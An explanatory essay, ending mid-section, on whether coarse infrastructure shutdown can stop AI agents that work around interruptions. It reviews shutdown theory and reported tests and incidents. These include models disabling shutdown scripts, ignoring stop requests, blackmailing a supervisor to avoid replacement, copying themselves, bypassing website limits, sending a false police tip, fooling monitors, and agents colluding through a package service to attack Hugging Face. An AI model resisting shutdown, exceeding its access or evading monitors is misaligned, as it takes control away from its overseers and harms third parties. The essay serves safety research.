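# Shutting down infrastructure to stop AI agents that do not anticipate shutdown

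## The argument that an agent which does not plan for shutdown can be switched off

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that carries out the model's requests, such as running code, sending an email or moving money. Companies let agents work for hours with little supervision, and sometimes an agent does something nobody asked for and people need to stop it. A targeted stop ends one agent, run or account and leaves everything else working. When that fails, or when nobody can tell which process is at fault, people can shut down a whole service, data centre or network, or revoke a set of passwords. Such a coarse shutdown also causes collateral damage to people and systems that had no part in the agent's activity.

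According to Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers who ask about safety by saying "We can always unplug it!" Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls shutdown a "natural objection" to the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence. The usual reply is that a capable agent would see the shutdown coming and take steps against it. Some agents may not, and a narrower argument covers only those that work around an interruption once it happens but do not hide from it or prepare for it. The argument is that such an agent stays recoverable, meaning that people can still end its activity and keep it ended, although they may not be able to undo the damage.

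### Reactive and anticipating agents

Suppose a parent switches off the household's wireless router at eleven each night to stop the children playing online games. Tom plays until the connection drops, then looks for another, and within a few minutes he is playing over his phone's mobile data. His sister Nina has known since dinner that the router would go off at eleven. By half past ten she has written down the neighbour's password, charged a spare phone, and persuaded her grandmother to ask for a later bedtime.

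Tom behaves like a reactive agent, which changes its behaviour only after an interruption. Nina behaves like an anticipating agent, which acts beforehand to make an interruption less likely or less effective. Tom is no more obedient than his sister, but a parent can stop him by taking his phone as well. To stop Nina, the parent must first find out about the password, the second phone and the grandmother.

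Discussions of shutdown often fail to distinguish hiding, preparing and working around. Hiding keeps people from learning that there is anything to stop, as when Nina dims her screen and pretends to be asleep. Preparing makes a shutdown less effective, through copies, spare access and allies that an agent collects in advance. Working around means looking for another route to the task after something has blocked the usual one, as Tom does with his phone. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) lists ways to interfere with a shutdown: "blocking, deceiving, promising, threatening, copying, distracting, hiding, negotiating". These need sorting here because they interfere at different points. An agent that hides well but keeps no copies ends with the first shutdown after somebody notices it, while one with twenty copies in plain view is easy to notice but hard to end. A workaround begins only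 once the block is in place, so anyone still watching has a chance to see it.

Working around an interruption can also become preparation for later ones. Once Tom has discovered on Monday that he can use his phone's mobile data, he has a backup connection on Tuesday, even though he never planned to have one. An agent that keeps notes or memories between runs could build up alternatives in the same way as it encounters more interruptions.

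### What each kind of cut removes

In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law handles the halting of dangerous machines, Perez (2026) argues that a shutdown can work even on a system that may be cleverer than the people stopping it, because the model is separate from the program that runs it. If a model produces text refusing to shut down, the refusal takes effect only if the program acts on it, and the program is conventional software. Revoking a credential, closing an account or severing a connection will therefore stop the program, whatever the model produces. The strongest argument for coarse shutdown is that it does not depend on the agent's cooperation, though what it achieves depends on which method people use.

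A compute cut stops the processes or machines on which the agent runs, so the agent can produce no further output. The files on disk remain, including the model and any notes the agent kept. Passwords and keys still work for any other process that holds them, and the cut does not affect jobs that the agent has already scheduled on other companies' machines. If people have only frozen a process, it may start again. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal controls into agent software, describes one remedy. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents inside closed-off environments called sandboxes, and deleting a sandbox cuts off its supervisor so that the frozen agent cannot resume.

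Credential revocation cancels the passwords, keys and tokens with which an agent reaches other systems. The agent keeps running and can still do anything that needs no login, but it can no longer use those credentials to open a database or spend from an account. Revocation can take effect even in places nobody has located. *Law at the Speed of AI* sets out a scheme in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents to which the agent has handed parts of its work. The scheme does not cover a password that the agent found in a file or an account that it opened for itself, because neither derives from the revoked credential.

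Network isolation blocks the connections through which an agent acts or spreads. The isolated agent still runs, and it can still alter anything isolated with it. Copies outside the isolated network keep running, and the effects of commands it sent earlier continue.

Responders will usually want more than one measure, because each leaves in place something that another would remove. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches the response to the severity of the incident. It recommends closer monitoring and isolating particular systems for less severe incidents. For more severe ones, it recommends splitting or shutting down networks, denying the system computing power, and coordinating the response between countries, which amounts to coarse shutdown in the full sense.

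### The argument in six steps

Written out, the case for relying on these levers against a reactive agent looks like this:

1. The agent does not prepare for a shutdown.
2. People therefore find it where they left it, on the machines and accounts they gave it.
3. They cut it off before it does more harm than they can accept.
4. The cut reaches every place where the agent runs.
5. People are willing to make the cut, whatever else goes down with it.
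6. The activity does not resume when the systems come back.

If all six premises hold, the agent is recoverable and shutting it down was worthwhile. An agent that people stop too late is also recoverable in the strict sense, since they did end its activity. The list includes a premise about timing because people who appeal to the off switch want it to keep them safe, and a shutdown after the disaster does little to achieve that.

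This argument combines claims that different authors hold separately. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) comes close to stating all of it, but includes no premise about planning. Its "simple shutdown argument" assumes that people can identify dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that these conditions can hold, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures, but they present the argument in order to qualify it.

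Thornley comes closest to supplying that missing premise in a passage about MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could not prevent them if it did, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. Thornley treats MuZero as the easy case before turning to harder ones. A reactive agent is harder because it may have read a great deal about shutdown and may have tools it could use to interfere. The definition guarantees only that it does not use them beforehand. Thornley's reasoning about MuZero therefore does not apply to a reactive agent that knows about shutdown and could interfere with it.

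Thorstad defends the shutdown objection on different grounds, arguing that nobody has yet shown why an agent on course for catastrophe would resist a request to shut down. That argument is about whether the agent would comply, while the six steps are meant to work even if it does not.

### Which steps depend on the agent and which on people

The premise that an agent does not anticipate shutdown supports the first steps of the argument and little else. A "reactive" agent, by definition, does not prepare for shutdown. It follows that people will find it where they left it, unless it has moved for some reason other than escaping a stop. An agent that has spread its work over forty machines to finish sooner has not prepared for shutdown, but shutting it down still means dealing with forty machines.

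Whether a shutdown comes in time depends on how fast the agent works and how soon somebody notices. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, which it can do without anticipating shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki divide an intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening, and point out that automatic limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. Such limits help where someone knew in advance which sign to watch for. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* describes only a small window in which a strategically capable system that is out of control still depends on computing and network resources that people can identify.

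Whether people can switch off an agent depends on where it runs and who controls those places. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward if the systems are in data centres. Once an AI system has spread widely across personal computers and similar devices, it is unclear whether shutting it down is technically feasible, and the ideas left for research include switching off parts of the electrical grid. Even inside data centres, according to Perez, the developer, the company deploying the agent and the infrastructure operator can usually each stop part of the system, but none of them can stop all of it. These obstacles result from arrangements the agent's owners made, mostly for convenience, rather than from anything the agent did.

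The losses a shutdown would cause can make an organisation unwilling to carry it out. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation may keep its legal authority and its physical access to the machines and still find it hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative to the system. For cases where full termination would cause significant loss, *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes narrowing the agent's permissions instead, on terms that the parties settle before any trouble starts. This partial solution only works if the narrower permissions still exclude the harm.

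A less obvious obstacle is that people fail to use a stop even when they have nothing to lose by using it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Perez recounts that riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Trained professionals do not always do better. Pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to. Perez also had two language models code a large set of reported AI incidents, and no stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that the study retained. That figure probably overstates the problem, because an incident that somebody halts early may never do enough harm to be reported. More relevant here, when a stop was possible in principle but absent, agentic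 systems mostly lacked a technical means of being stopped, and a lack of legal authority was the smaller problem.

A shutdown removes the agent's access, but a restart can give it back. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, OpenShell issues new credentials when someone restarts a sandbox, and the old ones stop working. This locks out anyone who kept the old credentials, but the same agent comes back with the same instructions and working access. In the example, Tom is playing again within five minutes of the parent turning the router back on at seven. To keep the activity from resuming, someone has to find out what caused it and change that before restarting the systems.

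### Why theorists expect agents to prepare

Much of the theory of shutdown suggests that it is wrong to assume a capable agent will not prepare for it. The oldest version of the reasoning concerns chess. Omohundro (2008) argued that a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous without very careful design, and the 2013 text explains why. The robot chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is its average score across possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. Its score is the number of games it wins. An unplugged robot wins no games, so any action that makes unplugging less likely raises the expected score, and the robot takes it. The robot would therefore protect itself even though nobody gave it a goal of surviving, and most other goals would lead to the same behavior.

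Omohundro then describes how the robot prepares for shutdown. It stores redundant copies of its data in several physical locations. It also makes copies of itself, or proxy agents that promote the same goal, and spreads them out so that losing any one matters less. Such an agent no longer runs only where people installed it, so shutting down one data centre does not stop all of it. Omohundro (2016) recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that audience members at early lectures stood up, red in the face, to dispute this conclusion.

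Thorstad objects that a real agent, unlike Omohundro's robot, may have many goals, and that some of them, such as respecting what people want, count against resisting people. Staying on could therefore help with one goal without serving the whole set. Omohundro partly allows for this, since he says the drives operate only where nothing in the agent's goals explicitly contradicts them. The two disagree about how often an agent's goals will do so.

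A much simpler machine can learn to avoid interruption out of habit, without reasoning about the future. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back in, for a reward of 0. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than staying in, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners wanted the boxes brought in. Repeated stops could in this way turn a reactive agent into something close to an anticipating one.

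Orseau and Armstrong wanted a learner that does not pick up this lesson. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, its own behaviour still tends towards what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Some common algorithms already qualify. The difference lies in how they estimate the value of an action. Q-learning, a standard method, adds the immediate reward *r* to the discounted value of the *best* action available in the next state:

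*r* + γ · max *Q*(next state, any action)

Here *Q* is the learner's current estimate of an action's value, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. If a person steps in and forces a different action, the estimate still uses the best one, so the interruption leaves no mark in the long run. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that the agent *actually took* next:

*r* + γ · *Q*(next state, action taken)

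Sarsa updates its value estimates using the agent's next action. If an interruption forced that action, its low value lowers the estimates, and the agent learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. In a small example from the paper, with γ at one half, an agent that acts as if nobody would interrupt it, but is interrupted at least half the time in one of its two states, collects a total reward of less than 1.75. An agent that never enters that state collects 1.8, so the problem is that an agent can get more reward by learning from interruptions. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating, after an interruption, with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

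These results are the best theoretical support for the first premise. Orseau and Armstrong extend them to an idealised learner that no real computer could run, but which learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. An agent can therefore be highly capable and still indifferent to interruption. But the guarantee has limits. It requires early interruptions to be rare enough for the agent to explore. It is unclear whether the approach extends easily to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly without estimating the value of each action and are used in much of the reinforcement training of today's language models. Interruptions that people announce in advance may need "a completely different solution". The proofs also cover only what an agent learns from past interruptions, not what it learns by reading an email about a planned shutdown.

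Thornley is concerned with agents of that more knowing sort. Picture an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, in which case it expects people to press it with probability *g*, or can interfere, which lowers the probability to *f*. Write *U* for the value it places on carrying on and *P* for the value it places on shutting down. In terms of simple averages, interfering beats leaving the button alone by

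(*g* − *f*) × (*U* − *P*)

which is positive whenever the agent prefers carrying on. If it prefers shutting down, the same reasoning leads it to get the button pressed. Thornley's first theorem reaches this result from weaker assumptions than the averaging of values. One of them is that the agent thinks at least one step ahead. Another is that it does not care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

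The second theorem implies that an agent discriminating enough to be useful can seldom lack a preference between being shut down and continuing. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can have a short run or a long one, each yielding from 0 to 5 facts. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and if the agent's preferences are complete and consistent, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of them. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it prefers one run to the other, and it can often get that run by tampering with the button.

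The third theorem adds patience, which can lead an agent to prepare against shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which is a modest amount of patience for a useful agent, and does not mind one step without discoveries before a shutdown. It then prefers finding nothing at first and 101 facts later to finding 50 facts and shutting down. So it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown at the next step, just as Nina charges the spare phone when she could be playing. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up in advance, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

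Thorstad replies that these theorems describe what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to do anything. A dog may prefer to eat something it found in the street but still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent asked to shut down learns that people see some danger in its continuing to run, and if it cares about what people want, it will not treat obeying and disobeying as equivalent. This is a good answer to the fear that agents will refuse a clear and urgent order, but a weaker answer to the fear that they will prepare to resist shutdown, because they would prepare before anyone gave an order. Until then, only the agent's standing goals restrain it, and what those goals contain is in dispute.

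The argument about reactive agents depends on whether an agent can plan far ahead about its task without planning at all for being stopped. Thornley doubts that an agent that failed to think even one step ahead could be useful. That seems right, but an agent might plan a month of software work in detail and still take no account of the shutdown button, because nothing in its training ever made the button matter. The theorems do not rule out such an agent, since they apply once an agent treats interference as an option and weighs the results. They also give no reason to expect agents to keep overlooking shutdown as they take on longer tasks and meet more interruptions. Current models sometimes interfere with shutdown in tests, and experiments can measure whether they ever do so ahead of time.

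## Tests of whether AI agents act before a shutdown or only after it

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research ran the best-known experiment on this question, reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, revised in January 2026. They gave a language model a list of maths problems and a command line on a closed-off test computer, where it ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, it received a warning that running the command again would start a script that shut the machine down. The model could run the command anyway and leave its task unfinished, or interfere with the script. According to Thorstad, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

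Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. With no instructions about shutdown, the three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted it in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding a line to the user's message telling the model to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instructions made clear that it should comply even at the expense of its current task, and in 2% when they said that shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

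The interference came after the notice but before the shutdown, which puts these models somewhere between Tom and Nina. A model that disables a script before it runs has acted ahead of the interruption. But it acted only one command ahead, and its only information about the shutdown came from a message announcing it. Similarly, if a parent calls up the stairs that the router in Tom's bedroom is about to go off, Tom may well block the door, even without having planned to earlier. If the parent cuts the power at the fuse box without warning, he has no chance to do so.

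Some versions of the experiment warned the models earlier. BlueDot, which trains people to work on AI safety, published a small rerun in which the opening instructions mention that a shutdown message may arrive. A model that planned as Nina does could have dealt with the shutdown script before fetching the first problem. The score would not show this, because it records only whether the model got past the shutdown, not when it started trying.

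The models could also reach the off switch, which was a script on the same computer they were operating. The surrounding program carried out the models' commands, including those aimed at the script. The experiment shows that some models will interfere with a shutdown when they can, but a technician who switched off the whole test machine from outside would have ended the run whatever the model wrote.

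### The dispute over unclear instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied in 2025 that the models had simply received conflicting instructions. The user had told them to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda strengthened the shutdown instruction and told three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Thorstad recounts that the resistance disappeared. It did not return when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, although an agent that cared about its own survival should have resisted most in that version.

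The BlueDot rerun, a one-week project by one participant, supports the reply on a small scale. It tested only OpenAI's o4-mini, with 100 runs for each wording. Under Palisade's wording, the model resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own, larger sample. It never resisted under the reply's wording, but with no cases in 100 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3% (3 divided by the number of runs) at the usual 95% level of confidence. Neither the reply's runs nor BlueDot's included Grok 4, the model Schlatter and colleagues had the most trouble with.

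Thorstad suggests that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. That holds only for the runs in which the models were told to comply. Without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and people who deploy agents will often forget to mention shutdown. Thorstad is more convincing in pointing out that this is one study of one task, in which the models could do no significant harm.

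The two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. The title of the Palisade paper attributes the behaviour to incomplete tasks, and the reply also attributes it to the models trying to finish what the user had asked for. This weakly supports the claim that present agents are reactive, because a model that interferes only to save its current task has no reason to prepare while nothing threatens that task. An agent that looks further ahead could have a reason to prepare, since it can predict on Monday that a shutdown on Friday would leave its work unfinished.

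### Stop requests in the middle of software work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on software work, which is much closer to what agents are normally used for than maths problems on a test machine. The study cut off records of agents and developers at work partway through, inserted a request to shut down, and examined what a model did next. The records came from 50 tasks in each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from 50 sessions in SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. Testing seven recent models with six wordings of the request at ten interruption points produced 63,000 responses.

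Their design also deals with a difficulty that any agent faces when a message orders it to stop, which is that an outsider may have planted the message. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature, to confirm that it came from the trusted operator. With this check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of cases on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without any means of checking, and in a further test they hid false stop requests in files and query results that the agent read as part of its task. The results for Terminal-Bench vary a great deal from model to model:

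| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a false request (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

On this benchmark, Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the request, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the requests it could not check. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all requests to stop, including forged ones. Unless the system provides a way to tell the owner from a stranger, an operator who relies on asking has to choose between an agent that sometimes ignores its owner and one that strangers can switch off. Shutting down the infrastructure avoids this problem because it works whether or not the agent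 believes the request is genuine.

In 77% of the 502 failures without a signature check, the agent carried on with the task without refusing or asking for a delay. When models gave reasons, they often said that the task came first, that they had nearly finished, or that the request looked suspicious. When Kimi K3 was warned that it had used most of its token budget and ordered to stop, it took this as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In all three datasets, models failed least often when told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits the explanation that models keep going to finish their work, since a cancelled task leaves nothing to finish.

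In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the failures came after the model had verified the signature on the request. Uncertainty about the sender's authority cannot explain these cases, although the model may have misjudged how urgent the request was. Biyani and colleagues also describe a run in which Kimi K3 confirmed a scheduled shutdown, then asked to postpone it because it had finished a fix but not yet submitted it. An employee might do the same with a half-written email, and a sensible employer would usually allow it, but the problem is that the agent decides when the request can wait.

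### Tests in which a model acted in advance

*ShutdownMod* starts when a request arrives, so it does not test what a model does if it learns of a shutdown beforehand. Anthropic tested this with Claude Opus 4 and published the results in May 2025. In one test, the model could read a fictional company's emails and work out from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* reports that this happened in 84% of test runs, even when the model learned that its replacement would have similar values. In another scenario, the model believed that it had already left Anthropic's servers for an outside machine, and it made backups of itself without prompting.

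This is full anticipation because the model acted before anyone had started the shutdown, and it tried to influence the person who would order it, as Nina does with her grandmother. Current agents may rarely behave this way, but we can't say that language models are unable to connect an email about a future shutdown with something useful to do now.

It is less clear how far the result applies to ordinary use, because the emails supplied both the threat and a means of countering it, and few real inboxes contain both. Models also change quickly, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing the misbehaviour in the original blackmail tests. But its newer case studies include models that act to protect another model from their users, and agents that alter records or hide a change to code.

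### Agents inside AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines AI agents used inside the companies that built them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited text of the models' reasoning. They also shared unpublished information on how staff used and monitored the models. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", its term for agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

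An assessment of the agents concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that they could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. This suggests that the company could have regained control if it had noticed something, looked into it and treated the shutdown as urgent.

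METR's reasons have more to do with agents' skill than with a failure to look ahead. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse when the work required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of what an opponent would do. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, explains that this matters for shutdown because an agent that is to last for weeks must get a long series of steps right without one serious mistake, while cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring each record what it does. When METR's tester gave Anthropic's best internal models 32 strategies for subverting the company's monitoring, half of them effective, the models did little better than chance at identifying which ones were.

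That tester, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile model. He thought the monitoring might well miss any single harmful action, but that an agent would need many actions to achieve anything substantial. He expected the company to catch such an agent within days, or weeks at most, and then reverse most of what it had done. Rein disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but METR says the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming. METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so a model would have to brainstorm in text that monitors can read.

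The motive that METR found most plausible was to finish a task, or seem to have finished it, which had little to do with survival. Agents routinely overstepped their instructions or deceived people for this reason on hard tasks. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to use a particular older model through an account that had run out of credit. It searched online, found somebody offering a free AI model, and used that instead. An agent that is short of computing power could start a small rogue deployment for the same reason. METR knew of no case, outside artificial scenarios, in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

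This supports the first premise of the argument for coarse shutdown and undermines the second. An agent that takes extra machines to finish a job has not prepared for a shutdown, but people who cut off only the machines they know about will miss the extra ones.

METR's evidence also counts against the assumption that reactive agents do not hide. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR's spring report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and that in some of them the agents tried to hide what they had done. They were mostly hiding shortcuts from whoever would judge their work. Such concealment has a similar effect to avoiding shutdown, though that is not its aim, because people cannot stop behavior they have not noticed.

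The terms on which the companies took part weaken the reassuring findings more than the worrying ones. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without public notice. Companies could also redact that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the report itself, and METR stands by its conclusions.

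METR did not expect the upper limit to last. It forecast that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust "in the coming months", and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) quotes the full report as saying this would happen "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring", so the forecast depends partly on what companies do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that public models were quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that this was becoming harder to measure. Skill at research is different from skill at staying hidden, but the spring conclusion rested on agents being poor at planning, which companies are working hard to improve.

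METR reviewed Anthropic again in October, on narrower terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. In the report, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that those capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly with scale. A company that plans its shutdown procedures around METR's spring assessment is relying on a description of models that are now most of a year old.

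### Workarounds on live websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of unintended actions Claude had taken on real websites, both during evaluations and in use by Anthropic staff. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic classes most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given. This is very close to the definition of a reactive agent.

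Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error in a university's public analysis tool, then ran commands on the university's server until it had completed its calculations. Claude Mythos 5 obtained public data that a local government charges for. Other cases look more like mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the last step of an online form but submitted it several times, apparently expecting one more confirmation page. The same model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal.

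People have a chance to notice a workaround, but they may not notice it for weeks. Claude submitted the police tip on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, more than ten weeks later. The police had marked the message as spam, and although the agent had made no effort to hide, somebody still had to read the transcript to find it.

Anthropic's response was itself coarse. It extended a cutoff of live internet access to all its internal evaluations, including those in which nothing had gone wrong. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that the restriction will stay until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic has also moved some public evaluations offline or dropped them. The cutoff protects outside websites whether or not Claude would have misbehaved,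 and the burden falls on Anthropic's own researchers.

According to The Tribune, Anthropic is also removing or repairing training environments that rewarded models for getting around restrictions on their tools. If that training helped teach models to get around restrictions they had already met, they may also learn to avoid restrictions in advance, since this can earn the same reward sooner. No model did so in the reported cases. Those cases also involved restrictions that left the agent running, with time to look for another way, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a shutdown.

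### What would count as evidence of anticipation

Suppose an agent copies its working files to a second machine an hour before a planned shutdown. It may have been preparing for the shutdown, or it may have been making an ordinary backup. To tell which, an observer needs to know whether the agent had learned of the shutdown and whether the copy helped with the task. The cleanest test is to run the same task twice, mentioning a planned shutdown in the agent's reading material only the first time. If the agent copies its files only in the run that mentions the shutdown, and the copying slows its work, convenience no longer explains the copying. The agent is giving up progress now to keep running later, as Thornley's patient agent does.

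A test of this kind must also give the agent opportunities to avoid shutdown. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant in *ShutdownMod*, because the test always delivers the request. They propose letting agents influence whether and when the request is sent. Their harness blocked the models' commands, and each trial ended with the response to a single request, so a model could not copy itself or learn from one shutdown how to avoid the next. They also note that they tested only goals given in the instructions. An agent with its own goals from training might resist more.

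Even if a test gave agents every opportunity to act before a shutdown and none did, the result would not settle much, partly because a test can miss rare behavior. Four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their SWE-chat trials. If those trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 cases in a million sessions. But the trials reuse 50 sessions, and responses within a session tend to be similar. If each session counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to 6%. Preparing for a shutdown probably depends on finding the right email at the right moment, which would make it even rarer and easier for a test to miss.

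The larger difficulty is that models can often tell when someone is testing them. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average for the two benchmarks was above 0.9 even before the shutdown request appeared. For the developers' sessions it was 0.43 before and 0.79 after, about the same as for a reference set of genuine deployment transcripts. Tests built from real work sessions are therefore harder to recognise, although the tested model may notice different things than an outside judge does. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also said the models may understand how people monitor them better than researchers believe.

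Agents that behave well only while watched weaken tests for anticipation more than most other tests. An agent that prepares for interruptions has to predict what people will do when they see it misbehave, and that prediction gives it a reason to behave well while they are watching. The agents most likely to prepare once deployed are therefore also the most likely to pass. A purely reactive agent has no such reason to change its behavior during a test, so a pass is good evidence mainly about the agents that worried people least.

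Because real incidents are not staged, investigating them avoids some of these problems. METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, with permission to run the models involved and study their training data. As The Decoder describes the proposal, investigators would establish how an agent's reasoning developed during the incident, whether the agent actively tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. METR published the proposal after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

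## How OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped a group of agents in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string called the flag. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test to learn what the models could do without them. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the others. All the sandboxes could reach one shared service, which OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software packages.

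The agents turned that package service into a message board and a way onto the internet. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

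People had at least four chances to stop agents of this kind that summer, and they took three of them.

### An alert, an outage and a rebuilt service

The message board began on 12 May, before the attack, when an agent in a training run left a note on the package service asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw some of this activity in late May, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. The leaders who handled July's first security incident, on 5 July, did not know about the board or understand why it mattered.

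On 26 June agents running ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. The next day a monitoring tool alerted staff to unusual network activity. Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the run.

A targeted stop on 27 June would have ended only one evaluation, which OpenAI could have run again later. The responders had already identified the right evaluation and had the means and authority to stop it, but they misjudged what they were looking at, much as riders in Somerville walked past the stop button beside the escalator. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can dismiss the alert within 30 minutes.

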